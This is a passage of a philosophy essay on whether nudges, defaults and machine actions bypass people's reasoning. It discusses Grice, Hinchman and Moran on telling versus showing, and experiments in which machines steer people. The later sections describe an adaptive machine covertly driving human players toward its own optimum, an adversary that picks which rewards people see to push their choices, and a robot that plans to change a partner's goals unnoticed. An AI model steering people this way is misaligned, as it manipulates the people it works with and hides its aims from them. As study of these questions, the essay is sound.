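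*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006), which Levy and his critics both cite, reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. It concludes that defaults work partly because the choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. According to *Nudging to donate organs* (2021), the participants were American university students, and most took the organ-donation default to be what policymakers recommended. The researchers used a scenario that wasn't about organ donation to test whether this belief made people stay with a default, and found that the perceived recommendation helped cause the choice.

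In one comparison from this work, some participants saw one of two options presented as the default, while others saw the two presented evenly. Those with a default more often explained their choice as what the experimenters wanted, which is some evidence that they were making an inference about the person who arranged the choice. But doing what someone wants is different from taking their advice, since a student may go along with an experimenter to be agreeable, without thinking that the experimenter knows which option is better.

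In a later experiment, reported in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022) gave 960 volunteers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, in one scenario about a deadly disease and another about an economic crisis. Some saw the certain option preselected, some saw the gamble preselected, and a baseline group saw neither. The researchers didn't explain the preselection. Afterwards they asked participants in the default groups which of four possible sources they thought it had come from, to explore whether such beliefs affect how well a default works. A link between people's beliefs and their choices would fit the idea that a default acts as an implicit recommendation better than the idea that it works purely through inertia. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have picked whichever source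 made their choice look sensible.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Nudging to donate organs* also describes a 2002 survey in 15 European Union countries, in which people were more willing to donate where the law presumed consent. They may have taken the law as a recommendation, but countries whose citizens already favoured donation may also have been more likely to pass such laws. Earlier studies of hypothetical choices had suggested that asking people for a yes or a no would increase donor registration more than letting them opt in. But it did no better when Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, let participants change their real donor status. Their experiment did not test implicit recommendations, but it is a reason for caution about what students say they would do with their organs.

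So people sometimes treat a default as a recommendation, and this probably accounts for part of its effect. The size of that part is unclear and may well vary with the setting. Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell (2025) propose in *Nudges for people who think* that a nudge's success depends on how well the arranger's understanding of the situation matches the chooser's, and on how much the choice matters to the chooser. If they are right, there may be no single answer for all defaults.

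### When the arranger recommends nothing

Many arrangements are not meant as recommendations. A shop may put food at eye level because it sells fastest, or because those shelves are easy to restock. Parmer notes that a default may be a quirk of how someone laid out the options, or may serve the interests of whoever set it.

Douglas uses such cases to object to Levy in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*. Suppose a woman assumes that every receipt she finds on the pavement was dropped to recommend the place that issued it. One day she finds a café receipt that somebody really did drop for that purpose. She correctly believes that there is a recommendation, but she hasn't recognised it, because she would have believed the same thing even if there weren't one. Douglas says that recognising a recommendation requires some sensitivity to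 whether one exists.

Douglas doubts that people have this sensitivity when food at eye level catches their attention. He suggests that if they did, explaining the purpose of the arrangement should make it more effective, but most studies find that it doesn't. In one experiment, moving healthier food to a more prominent place worked equally well whether or not the experimenters explained why they had moved it. This evidence is weaker than Douglas suggests. Shoppers may already assume that a shop arranges its food for a purpose, and so learn little from the explanation, or they may resent the hint about as much as they follow it, so that the two effects cancel out. A more informative test would be to tell some shoppers that the arrangement was random and see whether it still affected their choices.

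People who set defaults may not be recommending anything, even when they have a preference. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Power of Doing Nothing* describes an experiment by Margaret Neale and three colleagues in which participants played a game in pairs. The results contradicted scholars' general assumption that people trying to influence someone would use a default to do it. The researchers call this failure to use defaults "default neglect". If arrangers often set defaults without regard to what they want others to choose, a chooser who reads each default as a recommendation will often be wrong about what the arranger thinks.

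Levy can accept much of this, since someone who follows a recommendation that nobody made is still reasoning, just as someone who believes a lie is. But he would then have to separate the claim that nudges engage a person's reasoning from the claim that they give her reasons, which he treats as one. A nudge may engage her reasoning only by leading her to believe, mistakenly, that somebody has given her a reason. The evidence on defaults supports the first claim in some cases, but it supports the second only where the arranger has a view worth following and the chooser can, to some extent, tell.

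Douglas suggests to Levy that a nudge can perhaps communicate "you have a reason to choose this" without communicating that anybody recommends it. The person would count as recognising the reason if her response depended on whether she had it. For example, salad at eye level might prompt diners to think about which food they have most reason to eat, so that only those with a reason to eat salad take it. Douglas calls this rational filtering, and knows of no evidence that nudges typically work that way. Experiments could test whether they do.

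### Making people more rational without asking them

Andreas Schmidt, who wrote the overview of the ethics of nudging with Engelen, defends nudging without depending on recommendations. He uses an "ecological" conception of rationality, which Douglas sets out in detail. On this view, a way of deciding is rational in a type of environment to the extent that it reliably helps the person achieve her ends there, given her psychology. A rational way of deciding can be automatic, ignore relevant information and settle for an option that is good enough.

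This conception helps to separate two accusations that critics make against nudges. One is that a nudge works through an irrational process, and the other is that it leaves the person less rational than she would otherwise have been. A nudge could do the first without the second if it redirected an irrational process that would have operated anyway. Schmidt denies that either accusation holds in general. Many rules of thumb are rational in the settings where people use them, and a nudge can make them more rational by adapting the setting to the person. Suppose prisoners tend to take whatever food is at eye level, and the cafeteria staff put the healthiest food there. Most prisoners want to live to see their grandchildren. The same habit now serves that goal better, so by Schmidt's standard the prisoners choose more rationally than before.

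As Douglas points out, the result depends on how we describe the environment. "Take what is at eye level" may be a good rule in shops that put popular products there and a poor one in shops that stock their shelves for speed. It is also odd to credit the prisoners with better reasoning, since each of them still reaches for the nearest thing and the improvement comes from what the staff have put there. This does answer critics who say that nudging makes people decide badly, but it doesn't show that the prisoners responded to a reason for eating salad.

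In a 2020 reply to Schmidt, Grant Rozeboom draws a related distinction between making someone more rational and treating her as rational. He agrees that nudges often make people more rational, and thinks they often make people better at governing themselves too. But as Douglas reads him, treating someone as rational requires recognising her authority over her own decisions. If a colleague secretly puts caffeine in your decaf before a difficult meeting, you may reason better, but you could still complain that the decision about the coffee was yours.

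That complaint is mainly about respect, and it could be justified even if nothing in the meeting itself had bypassed your reasoning. Still, it shows that better decisions after a nudge are not evidence that the nudge gave people anything to consider.

### A grocer and a thirst drug

In his own defence of nudging, Parmer treats nudges as features of a situation that let people use a rule of thumb, such as "if you can't make an informed choice, do nothing" or "take the first option that is good enough". Someone can reason well with such a rule if it suits the situation and she can drop it when she sees reason to. An employee who takes the apples at the cafeteria entrance because they are good enough has made a judgment about them. If she suspects that the firm's "Wellness Guru" is there to cut costs, she can walk on and look at the other options. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested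 whether people's doubts interrupt a nudge in this way.

He then draws a warning from this defence. A grocer puts snacks with a high profit margin at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Shoppers take the first snack that seems good enough, which is a sensible way to buy a snack. By the time they reach the better ones, going back to return the first may not be worth the trouble. The grocer's plan works because the shoppers reason well throughout. If their judgment were erratic, he couldn't predict what they would pick up.

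Parmer regards this as manipulation, and thinks it undermines the shoppers' autonomy in some way other than by damaging their reasoning. That seems right, and it limits what a defence like Levy's can achieve, because an arrangement can engage someone's reasoning and still be harmful, as a lie can.

Douglas worries that the defences also cover influences that fail to treat people as rational agents. In his main example, a prison cafeteria is cool, so prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body itself produces when it needs water. They tell the prisoners what they are doing and why, but there is nowhere else to eat. Some prisoners get thirsty and take a cup of water. Most people would say that the spray fails to treat the prisoners as rational agents. Yet neither of the accusations that Schmidt rejects applies to the spray, because thirst usually serves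 people's ends and here the hormone makes it serve them better.

It is hard to say what distinguishes the spray from a nudge. The spray acts on the body, but so does speech, which has to shake the eardrum before anyone can consider it. The spray also needn't bypass the last stage, at which the person decides, because the prisoners might feel thirsty, think about whether they want water and then decide to have some. The obvious remaining answer is that the spray doesn't give them a reason. Levy can't easily use this answer if he accepts the filtering account, because Douglas can stipulate that the drug works much better on dehydrated prisoners. Their response then depends on whether they have a reason to drink, which is the only condition that salad at eye level had to meet under that account.

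Douglas argues that defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between nudges and the spray or accept that some brain interventions without consent treat people as rational. Accepting this may be less shocking than it sounds. A drug that makes thirst follow dehydration more closely corrects a signal the person already relies on, a little as glasses do. Forcing glasses on someone would still be wrong, and Douglas notes that the spray may violate the prisoners' right to bodily integrity. Some of our discomfort may come from that rather than from a belief that the drug bypasses their reasoning. Still, the example shows how little "responding to a reason" can mean if the person need not see anything as counting in favour of what she does.

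### Whether unavoidable influence excuses deliberate influence

If something has to stand at eye level, it can seem pointless to ask whether putting salad there bypasses anyone's reasoning. Likewise, a doctor must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Schmidt and Engelen add that removing a nudge doesn't restore people's rationality, since the arrangement before it influenced them too. The philosopher Victor Kumar denies that nudging is inevitable, partly because a nudge may add an influence where there was none before. Levy answers that without the nudge, some other feature of the situation would probably have guided the person just as much.

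The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deliberate influence is not justified merely because some accidental influence of the same kind is inevitable. In the standard counterexample to that justification, a man on a packed subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, deliberately bumps his rival out of the door. One could object that the bump harms the rival, while putting salad at eye level is supposed to help. But suppose the man instead nudges a stranger clear of the closing doors. That seems acceptable because it helps the stranger, and it would be just as acceptable on an empty train, so the crowding doesn't justify the push in either case.

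The inevitability argument holds up only as a point about alternatives. A critic can't demand a cafeteria with no arrangement, and, as Schmidt and Engelen observe, the real alternative to a public nudge is often a layout that some company chose just as deliberately. That may be a good reason to prefer the nudge, but it is irrelevant to whether either layout bypasses the diner's reasoning, and people who use the argument often assume that both do.

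The critics think a nudge is worse than an accident because it is deliberate. On Levy's account, being deliberate can make a nudge better, because only an arrangement that somebody chose can convey a recommendation. A cook might infer what a knowledgeable colleague thinks from plates the colleague put on the left, but not if the plates were there by chance.

### Back to the plates on the left

The stack gives the cook one reason even without Levy's argument. If it saves her a few steps, fetching plates from the left is more convenient, and whoever moved them has created a new reason. Douglas allows that a cafeteria might do the same by placing food where it is easiest to reach. But this is a reason to fetch plates from the left, not to pass them there, and it has nothing to do with the hot pans.

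The stack may also express a recommendation to use the left-hand pass. For Douglas, an arrangement does this when the person behind it acted on a judgment that the chooser has reason to go along. The robot's score for left-hand handovers is not a judgment about the cook, but its engineers may have made one. If they set the score because of the pans, the stack conveys their advice. If they set it to spare the robot's motor, the stack conveys no advice to her, even though the plates look the same.

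In most kitchens, the people who work there put things where they are useful, so a cook who goes along with the layout is following a good rule. By Schmidt's standard, the rule is rational in that environment. It becomes less reliable when a machine that maximises its own score starts putting things away, and the cook may not realise that her environment has changed. The robot that spares its motor but strains her back would then, like the grocer, benefit from a habit that normally serves her well.

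We could test whether she is responding to a recommendation by telling her that the plates are on the left only because the dishwasher unloads there. If she had taken the stack as advice about where to pass, she now has less reason to follow it, and we should expect her to reconsider which side is better. If she keeps passing on the left without reconsidering, she probably wasn't acting on advice. She might still be saving herself a few steps, so the experimenter should also put the plates an equal distance from both sides.

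## What telling someone adds to showing them

A cook who treats a stack of plates as advice has to guess that somebody meant it that way, which she doesn't have to do if the robot says "pass on the left". Some philosophers think that speaking also makes the speaker answerable to her for what they say, in a way that a stack of plates could not.

### Letting someone know and telling them

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) starts from two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full when it still has empty seats, because the conductor can make a mistake. Grice wanted to know what it takes for a person to mean something in the way the conductor does.

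Telling someone something takes more than intending to make them believe it. If you leave someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene to make a detective suspect its owner, you haven't told the detective anything, and the trick fails if he sees what you are doing. Being open about the intention isn't enough either. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, wanting her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. A man leaves out the china his daughter has broken so that his wife will find it. Grice thinks that these people deliberately and openly let someone know something without telling anyone anything.

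In his example, you show Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being much too familiar with Mrs. X. Mr. X would suspect his wife even if he had found the photograph by accident. If you draw the scene instead, the drawing will worry him only if he thinks you are trying to inform him and not just doodling. So a person who tells someone something intends to produce a belief, intends the other person to recognise this, and intends that recognition to help produce the belief.

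Grice applies the same idea to getting people to act. To get a greedy man out of your room, you could throw a pound note out of the window or point to the door. He will go after the money whether or not he realizes you want him to leave, but pointing works because he understands what you want. Likewise, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving.

Version (a) resembles the policeman standing in the road. The robot's refusals leave the cook only the left-hand pass, whatever she thinks the robot is trying to do. Version (d) resembles the wave. Waving, pointing and drawing don't require speech, so Grice's distinction is not between words and actions. The slow demonstration in version (b) could fall on either side of it. If the cook simply sees that the left-hand pass works, the demonstration resembles the photograph. If she takes it seriously because she sees that the robot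 is slowing down for her benefit, it is closer to telling. Grice makes a similar point about a deliberate frown, which conveys displeasure only if the onlooker takes it as meant to do so. A cook who noticed that the slowness was deliberate but didn't know its purpose might learn little from it.

Another of Grice's examples bears directly on bypassing. Suppose you tell a man that whenever you grunt in a special way you want him to blush, and from then on he blushes whenever he recognises the grunt. Recognising your intention makes him blush, but Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything. For it to mean something, the man's recognition would have to be "a reason and not merely a cause". A cook who obeys "pass on the left" by reflex is in much the same position.

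People who are shown something can still reason about it. Mr. X reasons from the photograph, which is probably better evidence than the drawing. On Grice's account, telling differs from showing in that the listener's reason depends on someone having openly offered it.

### What a speaker takes on

Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that telling someone something invites them to trust you. In his example, a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. He doesn't think this gives him any reason to believe that it is noon. She would feel slighted, Hinchman says, because the man has turned down her invitation. She would have much less to complain about if he had merely overheard her telling someone else and paid no attention. He could also doubt the time without slighting her if he had just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because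 he would then be doubting the watch.

A speaker who issues this invitation takes on a responsibility. If the listener accepts the invitation, he can demand that she back up the claim, and can complain that she misled him if she has nothing to offer. Hinchman gives the example of a couple, Stephen and Anna, on their way home from a visit to her parents. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, but he knows that telling her so will start a row. Instead he muses, as if to himself, that her mother looked sad and that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. If he does this well enough, Anna will think she has overheard a private thought. She then has evidence of what he believes, but not the right to make him justify it that telling her would have given her. Stephen has steered her with words while avoiding the responsibility that comes with telling. A robot would be doing something similar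 if it remarked to an apparently empty kitchen that the right side gets hot.

An apology shows what responsibility adds. Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, points out that someone's face and behaviour may show his remorse more clearly than any words could. We may still want him to say he is sorry, because he then owns up to his remorse and addresses it to us. Moran thinks the same is true of beliefs. We can learn what people believe by watching them, but they may not know what they have revealed, so we have to work out for ourselves how much their belief is worth. Someone who asserts something, by contrast, accepts "the burden of responding to a request for clarification, interpretation or justification".

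A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a simpler case. If a friend gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously after another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he tells you there is beer there, he also gives you a right to complain if there isn't. You can reason that he would hardly have risked that complaint without good grounds for what he said.

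The reviewer reads Hinchman as saying that only the person addressed gets this kind of reason, and Moran as holding that someone who overhears the remark gets the same reason to believe it, even though only the person addressed may complain. Similarly, only the police can enforce a speed limit, but it gives every driver a reason to expect that others won't go much faster. Moran's view seems more plausible here, because a cook who overhears the robot telling a colleague about the hot pans has as much reason to keep her hands away as the colleague does.

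Version (e), then, gives the cook a claim that she can question, deny and hold against the speaker. She could reply "No hot pans came out on the right yesterday" to what the robot said, but not to a stack of plates. How much this is worth depends on who or what is speaking. Moran holds that only a speaker who is conscious of what they are doing can give their word on something. By that standard, a robot that plays a recorded sentence gives no assurance, but its engineers might stand behind the sentence, and the cook could still go and look at the pans.

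Telling also leaves a lot hidden. Grice observes that if you give a man information to get him to do something, what you want him to do isn't part of what you mean. The robot in version (e) openly intends the cook to believe something about the pans, but it needn't reveal that it scores left-hand passes higher. It may also withhold relevant evidence, like the persuaders in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, who give sound arguments for a conclusion they think justified. For example, it might mention the hot pans but not the strain on the cook's back. She could challenge anything it said, but nothing would prompt her to ask about her back.

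### When an action is better evidence

Moran accepts that behaviour can be more reliable evidence of what people think than their words, since speakers can lie and may not know their own minds. He uses this to argue that statements can't work merely as evidence, because if they did, people would do better to ignore speech and watch for other signs. A footprint or a cigarette end also stops being good evidence once we learn that somebody left it to make us believe something, yet speakers always make statements deliberately, and usually for that same purpose.

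The reviewer rejects both parts of the argument. First, speech is often the only way to find out what someone believes. Nobody could work out Moran's views on telling by watching him read Proust. Second, a planted footprint loses its value because we imagine that someone planted it to frame an innocent man, but someone could also leave evidence for our benefit. This reply seems right, and it matters for steering by action, because a cook who discovers that the robot staged its slow left-hand pass for her has still seen that the pass works.

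Actions can even be better evidence than words when they are hard to fake. The robot can easily say "the left is better" whether or not it is true. But it loses time whenever it refuses a plate on the right, so the cook can infer that it puts left-hand passes ahead of saving time. This is good evidence of the robot's priorities but poor evidence of her interests, since a robot meant only to spare its own motor might accept the same delay. She learns more about the pass itself from the demonstration, because the robot would find it hard to fake an easy handover while she watched, although it could choose the one occasion when the handover happened to be easy.

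### Orders and deference

Most of the argument for telling concerns claims, and "pass on the left" is an instruction, not a claim. *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Hinchman's companion paper, notes that if Stephen tells Anna to be kinder, he is commanding her, not testifying, and that the command may or may not be advice. The cook may infer that there is probably some reason for the robot's instruction, but she could infer the same about the stack of plates.

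Philosophers disagree about whether advice is basically an instruction, such as "water your seedlings after you plant them", or an assertion relevant to the decision. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, argues that it can be either, or even a question, because advising is a way of deliberating together. On this view, a robot that asked "where do the hot pans come out?" might be a better adviser than one that said "pass on the left", because the cook would have to work out the reason herself.

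Even when an adviser makes a claim, the listener may rely on it so heavily that she stops judging for herself. Hinchman says that a speaker who tells someone something takes on part of the responsibility for the listener's belief, whereas evidence leaves that responsibility with the listener. If the aim is to exercise the cook's own judgment, this could be a point in favour of showing her the pans. Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, ask whether people can govern themselves while letting trust in someone else govern them. They give two reasons to think this must be possible: a good life depends on trusting relationships, and self-obsessed people often get in their own way. These reasons suggest that some deference is compatible with self-government, but they don't establish how much.

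In *Advising as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman argues that it is normally reasonable to trust advice if there is some evidence that the adviser isn't purely self-interested. The person taking the advice needn't look for signs that the adviser is untrustworthy, but has to be sensitive to them. So the cook is still responding to reasons when she defers to the robot if she would reconsider on learning that it was sparing its motor, but probably not if she would carry on regardless. Her trust also needn't determine what she believes. In one of Hinchman's examples, a man trusts someone to report the weather accurately but knows that the "window" she is looking at is a realistic painting.

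A speaker can also discourage deference. Hinchman imagines correcting someone about the history of a paradox, then adding "don't take my word for it" and directing them to the ancient source. In his view, the speaker still asserts the claim but withdraws the invitation to trust. The robot could likewise tell the cook that hot pans come out on the right and suggest that she look for herself.

### Reasons that nobody asked for

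Many philosophers regard giving reasons as the model of respectful influence. Writing about moral disagreement, Galley (2026) assumes in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that offering people reasons is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering reasons can also be disrespectful. This happens when someone offers them because they distrust the other person's ability to recognise or weigh them, the offer conveys that distrust, and it intrudes on a decision that belongs to the other person.

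Suppose a cook with twenty years' experience is deciding how to work in a new kitchen. Before she has finished, the robot explains twice about the hot pans. The explanation is true and relevant, and she can follow it easily. The robot hasn't bypassed her reasoning, but it has told her the answer before she could reach it herself, and repeating the explanation suggests that she couldn't have. The robot would have interrupted her less by stacking the plates on the left.

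Philosophers who have replied to Tsai disagree about how serious this problem is. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that giving reasons can be wrong in this way, but holds that the wrong lies in going against the person's will and not, as Tsai thinks, in undermining the value of her life. Bondy (2024) is more critical of Tsai, and argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what she believes or understands. If the problem is that the persuader goes against the person's will, he can easily avoid it by asking whether she wants to hear the reasons and stopping if she says no. Never giving reasons would be an odd solution, since withholding them because you think someone can't follow them expresses the same distrust.

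### The five versions compared

The table compares the five versions in four respects, for a case where the robot can understand and answer a simple question and nobody has told the cook how the robot scores handovers.

| What the robot does | Does it supply a reason? | Is the intention open? | Can the cook answer back? | Is there a claim she can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reaches only from the left | Yes, but one the robot created by refusing the right-hand pass | Partly: she can probably see what it is after, but not why | Only by holding plates out on the right, where it refuses them | No claim, though she can test whether it keeps refusing |
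| (b) Shows the left-hand pass slowly | Yes: evidence that the pass works | Yes, if she sees that the slowness is for her | Only by copying the pass or ignoring it | Yes, in effect: she can try the pass |
| (c) Stacks plates on the left | A small one, if it saves her steps | No, unless she guesses it | Only by moving the plates | No, unless she reads the stack as a recommendation |
| (d) Says "pass on the left" | Only if she has grounds to trust the robot | Yes, though not its purpose | Yes: she can refuse or ask why | No, until it gives a reason |
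| (e) Says so and mentions the hot pans | Yes: the pans | Yes, though it may have further aims | Yes: she can also dispute the reason | Yes: she can look at the pans |

Version (e) does best overall because it gives the cook a reason, not simply because it uses words. The bare instruction in (d) also uses words, but it gives her less to think about than the demonstration does. A robot could convey the reason without speaking, by pointing to the right whenever a hot pan comes out on that side. The cook would see what the robot was pointing out and could check it on the spot.

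The clearest advantage of speech is that the partner can answer back, but this helps only if the answer can change the robot's aim. Suppose the cook says that passing on the left hurts her back. If the robot uses her words only to update g, its model of how she responds, it may find a more effective way to get plates on the left. Her objection to the aim itself has no effect unless what she says can change the reward function R or lead an engineer to change it.

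## Experiments in which machines steer people by actions alone

A machine that never speaks can still change what it is best for someone to do, as a toy game shows. A person picks a number h, a machine answers with a number m, and the person tries to keep this cost as low as possible:

(h − 1)² + (h − m)²

The first term draws the person towards 1, and the second draws them towards whatever the machine plays. Suppose the machine follows the rule m = Lh, where the slope L sets how strongly it reacts and in which direction. The person's cost is then (h − 1)² + (1 − L)²h², which is lowest at

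h = 1/(1 + (1 − L)²)

If L is 0, the machine always plays 0, and the person does best at 0.5, for a cost of 0.5. If L is −2, the machine plays −2 times the person's action, so it responds to 0.3 with −0.6. The person now does best at 0.1, for a cost of 0.9. The person optimises correctly both times, but the machine has changed which action is best. In the kitchen, a robot that refuses plates on the right similarly changes the cook's best choice.

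To reach 0.1, the person has to allow for the machine's reaction. Someone who treats the machine's latest number as fixed could get stuck at 0.25, which is the best reply to the machine's −0.5 but has a cost of 1.125. A person could reach 0.1 by working out the formula, or by trying different numbers until the cost stopped falling. Either method leads to the same final choice, so an experimenter who recorded only the choices couldn't tell whether the person had reasoned about the machine.

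### People playing against a hidden machine

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden had people play a game of this kind in three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants set h by moving a cursor from side to side, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, which they were instructed to keep as small as possible. The screen never showed the machine's number.

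The person's cost was

½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

and the machine's was ½m² + h² − hm. The person would ideally have h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, while the machine would ideally have both at 0. Neither side controls both numbers, so play has to settle somewhere else or one side has to bring the other round. The table shows where game theory predicts that play will settle under each of the machine's methods, with the costs that follow from the two formulas.

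| Situation | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Experiment 1, machine never reacts | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Experiment 1, machine reacts at once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Experiment 2, after repeated updates | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Experiment 3, after repeated updates | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting m to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, m stayed at −0.2, and people settled near −0.2 too. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. At the fastest speed, the machine copied h, and people moved to about 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads and chooses with the other's reply in mind; here the person led and did better as a result.

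As Chasnov and colleagues point out, people who had adjusted step by step as if the machine's number were fixed would have ended up at −0.2 at any speed. So people's behaviour did take the machine's reply into account, but they need not have been thinking strategically. When the machine copies h almost instantly, the bar already reflects its reply by the time the person looks. Someone could find 0.2 by watching the bar and nudging the cursor, without suspecting that anything was replying.

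In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it. It played pairs of trials using two versions of a rule that differed only by a constant, and measured how far the person's typical position shifted between them. It then switched to the rule that would be best if people always reacted that way, and repeated the process ten times. The slope of the machine's rule moved significantly towards the predicted value, though the shift in people's positions was not statistically significant. The changes made the outcome better for the person and worse for the machine, so having a better model of its partner doesn't necessarily improve a machine's own outcome.

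The machine in the third experiment used a cruder method that worked much better. It again played trials in pairs, this time with two slightly different slopes, and then moved its slope further in the direction of whichever had given it the lower cost. It didn't estimate what the person wanted or how they would respond.

The formula for the person's cost shows why this works. With the rule m = Lh, the only part of the cost that differs between the two sides of the screen is (2/15 − (22/75)L)h. The machine started with a slope of 1, which makes this term −0.16h, so the person's cost is lowest slightly to the right, at 0.2. As the machine lowers the slope, the advantage of moving right shrinks, and it disappears when L is 5/11. The person's best position is then exactly 0, the machine's target. After ten rounds, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from its lowest possible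 value, although its slopes had not quite reached the predicted value.

Chasnov and colleagues describe this as steering play to the machine's optimum and leaving the human worse off. The experiment demonstrates control more clearly than harm, because the predicted rise in the person's cost is modest. It goes from 0.080 to 0.096, still well below the 0.144 predicted against a machine that never reacted. The cost was also only the height of a bar and didn't affect participants' pay, which was a flat $2.

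People went where the machine wanted without ever seeing what it did. But their positions were close to the best available to them under each rule, so the machine did not bypass their reasoning on an account that requires them to respond worse to reasons. They couldn't easily influence the rule itself, however. To do that, a player would have to notice that the machine was changing its rule in response to their play, and accept a taller bar for a few trials to push the rule back the other way. Chasnov and colleagues accept that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at this higher level, though the machine could then go a level higher still. The researchers saw no such contest, and suggest that limits on people's and machines' computing resources may explain why. It is at least as likely that the contest didn't arise because the machine's moves were hidden, which left participants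 with almost no information to work out what it was doing.

A follow-up could show the machine's number to half of the participants. If those participants resisted the steering, the original players probably lacked information. If they moved to 0 anyway, seeing the machine's moves was not enough to help them. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) studies how the speed of the AI's adjustments and the way the screen displays the cost affect a similar game. It too uses Nash and Stackelberg equilibria to predict the outcome.

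### An adversary that arranges the rewards

A machine can steer people by changing what is best for them, or by exploiting how they learn which option is best. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed the second method in 2020. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple tasks, trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network, and then tested the adversary on people.

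In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each option would pay out, and it had to make both pay equally often over the whole session. People saw only the result of the option they picked, yet they chose the adversary's target about 70 percent of the time. To do this, an adversary can place the target's rewards on turns when the person is likely to choose it, and use up the other option's rewards on turns when the person probably won't choose that option. In another task, the adversary ordered a series of signals so that people made more mistakes in responding to them. In a third, it acted as the partner in an investment game.

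People who prefer the option that has rewarded them more often are responding to evidence, but a program selected that evidence to influence their next choice. In most settings, the rewards someone finds are a fair sample of the rewards on offer, and a person who assumes this will usually learn the truth. The adversary makes that assumption false without saying anything untrue. This affects the person's reasoning much as the lie about hot pans does. Some people may instead have formed no view about the options and merely drifted towards whatever had just rewarded them. Total choices can't distinguish these people from those who wrongly concluded that the target was better.

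### Robots that plan with a model of human learning

The adversary needed a model of how people learn in order to mislead them, but a robot can use the same kind of model to teach. Tian and colleagues start from the observation that someone who controls a robot arm for the first time has mistaken ideas about how it moves. They represent these ideas as a set of numbers, θ, which could stand for the person's estimate of the arm's inertia, their goal or their preferences about how to do the task. As the person watches what happens, θ changes:

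next θ = f(starting θ, everything seen and done so far)

The robot isn't given f, so it learns an approximation from recordings of people getting used to the task, assuming that each person acts roughly as well as their current θ allows. It then treats θ as part of the state of the world, alongside the position of the arm. This lets it plan how to change θ by choosing what the person will see next, much as an ordinary robot plans how to move a cup.

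In the experiments, the arm's movement was an even blend of the person's command and the robot's. But Tian and colleagues' model assumes that the person doesn't account for the robot's share: "in the human's mind, the robot is not exerting any control effort". They say that this suits cases where someone is working alone or isn't aware of how the robot is guiding them. The assumption also keeps the mathematics manageable, but it matters a great deal to whether steering bypasses reasoning, because the robot plans for a partner who doesn't know that it is steering.

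### Changing a simulated person's goal

Tian and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people. In one simulation, a person wants to use the arm to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room, which the robot's sensors have detected. In another, the person wants to reach for a cup in a straight line, but the robot has information that such grasps tend to fail and that it is better to move above the cup and then straight down.

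In these simulations, the robot was rewarded only for doing the task properly and departing as little as possible from the person's commands, not for changing the person's mind. A robot whose model treated people as unchanging kept working against its partner and eventually did whatever the person commanded. A robot that planned with the learning model resisted the person's commands more strongly at first, until the simulated person adopted the better tray or path, and then had less to correct. The influence emerged because it let the robot get the task done with the least correction overall.

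The simulated person changed their mind by inferring which goal or preference would make each of the arm's movements likely. One version of this person did so by shifting θ gradually, and another by updating their beliefs using probability theory. If the arm kept drifting towards the left-hand tray, the simulated person came to want that tray. The learning rule took no account of how full the trays were, so the person ended up with the right goal without learning why it was right.

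A real person might behave differently. Someone who felt the arm pulling left might look at the trays and see that the others were full, in which case the pull would have worked by directing their attention to the trays. Or they might take the pull as a recommendation from a robot with good sensors, which is how Levy would probably interpret it. But they can't take it as a recommendation if they think they are producing the movement themselves, as they are assumed to in the model. Tian and colleagues also note that one could describe the simulated person as keeping a fixed aim and changing only a subgoal, since they wanted all along to put the object somewhere it would fit. That description makes the change sound more benign, but the person still knows no more about the trays.

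The simulations show that a planner will change people's goals when doing so improves its results, if people learn as its model assumes. They can't test whether that assumption is true.

### Teaching by exaggeration

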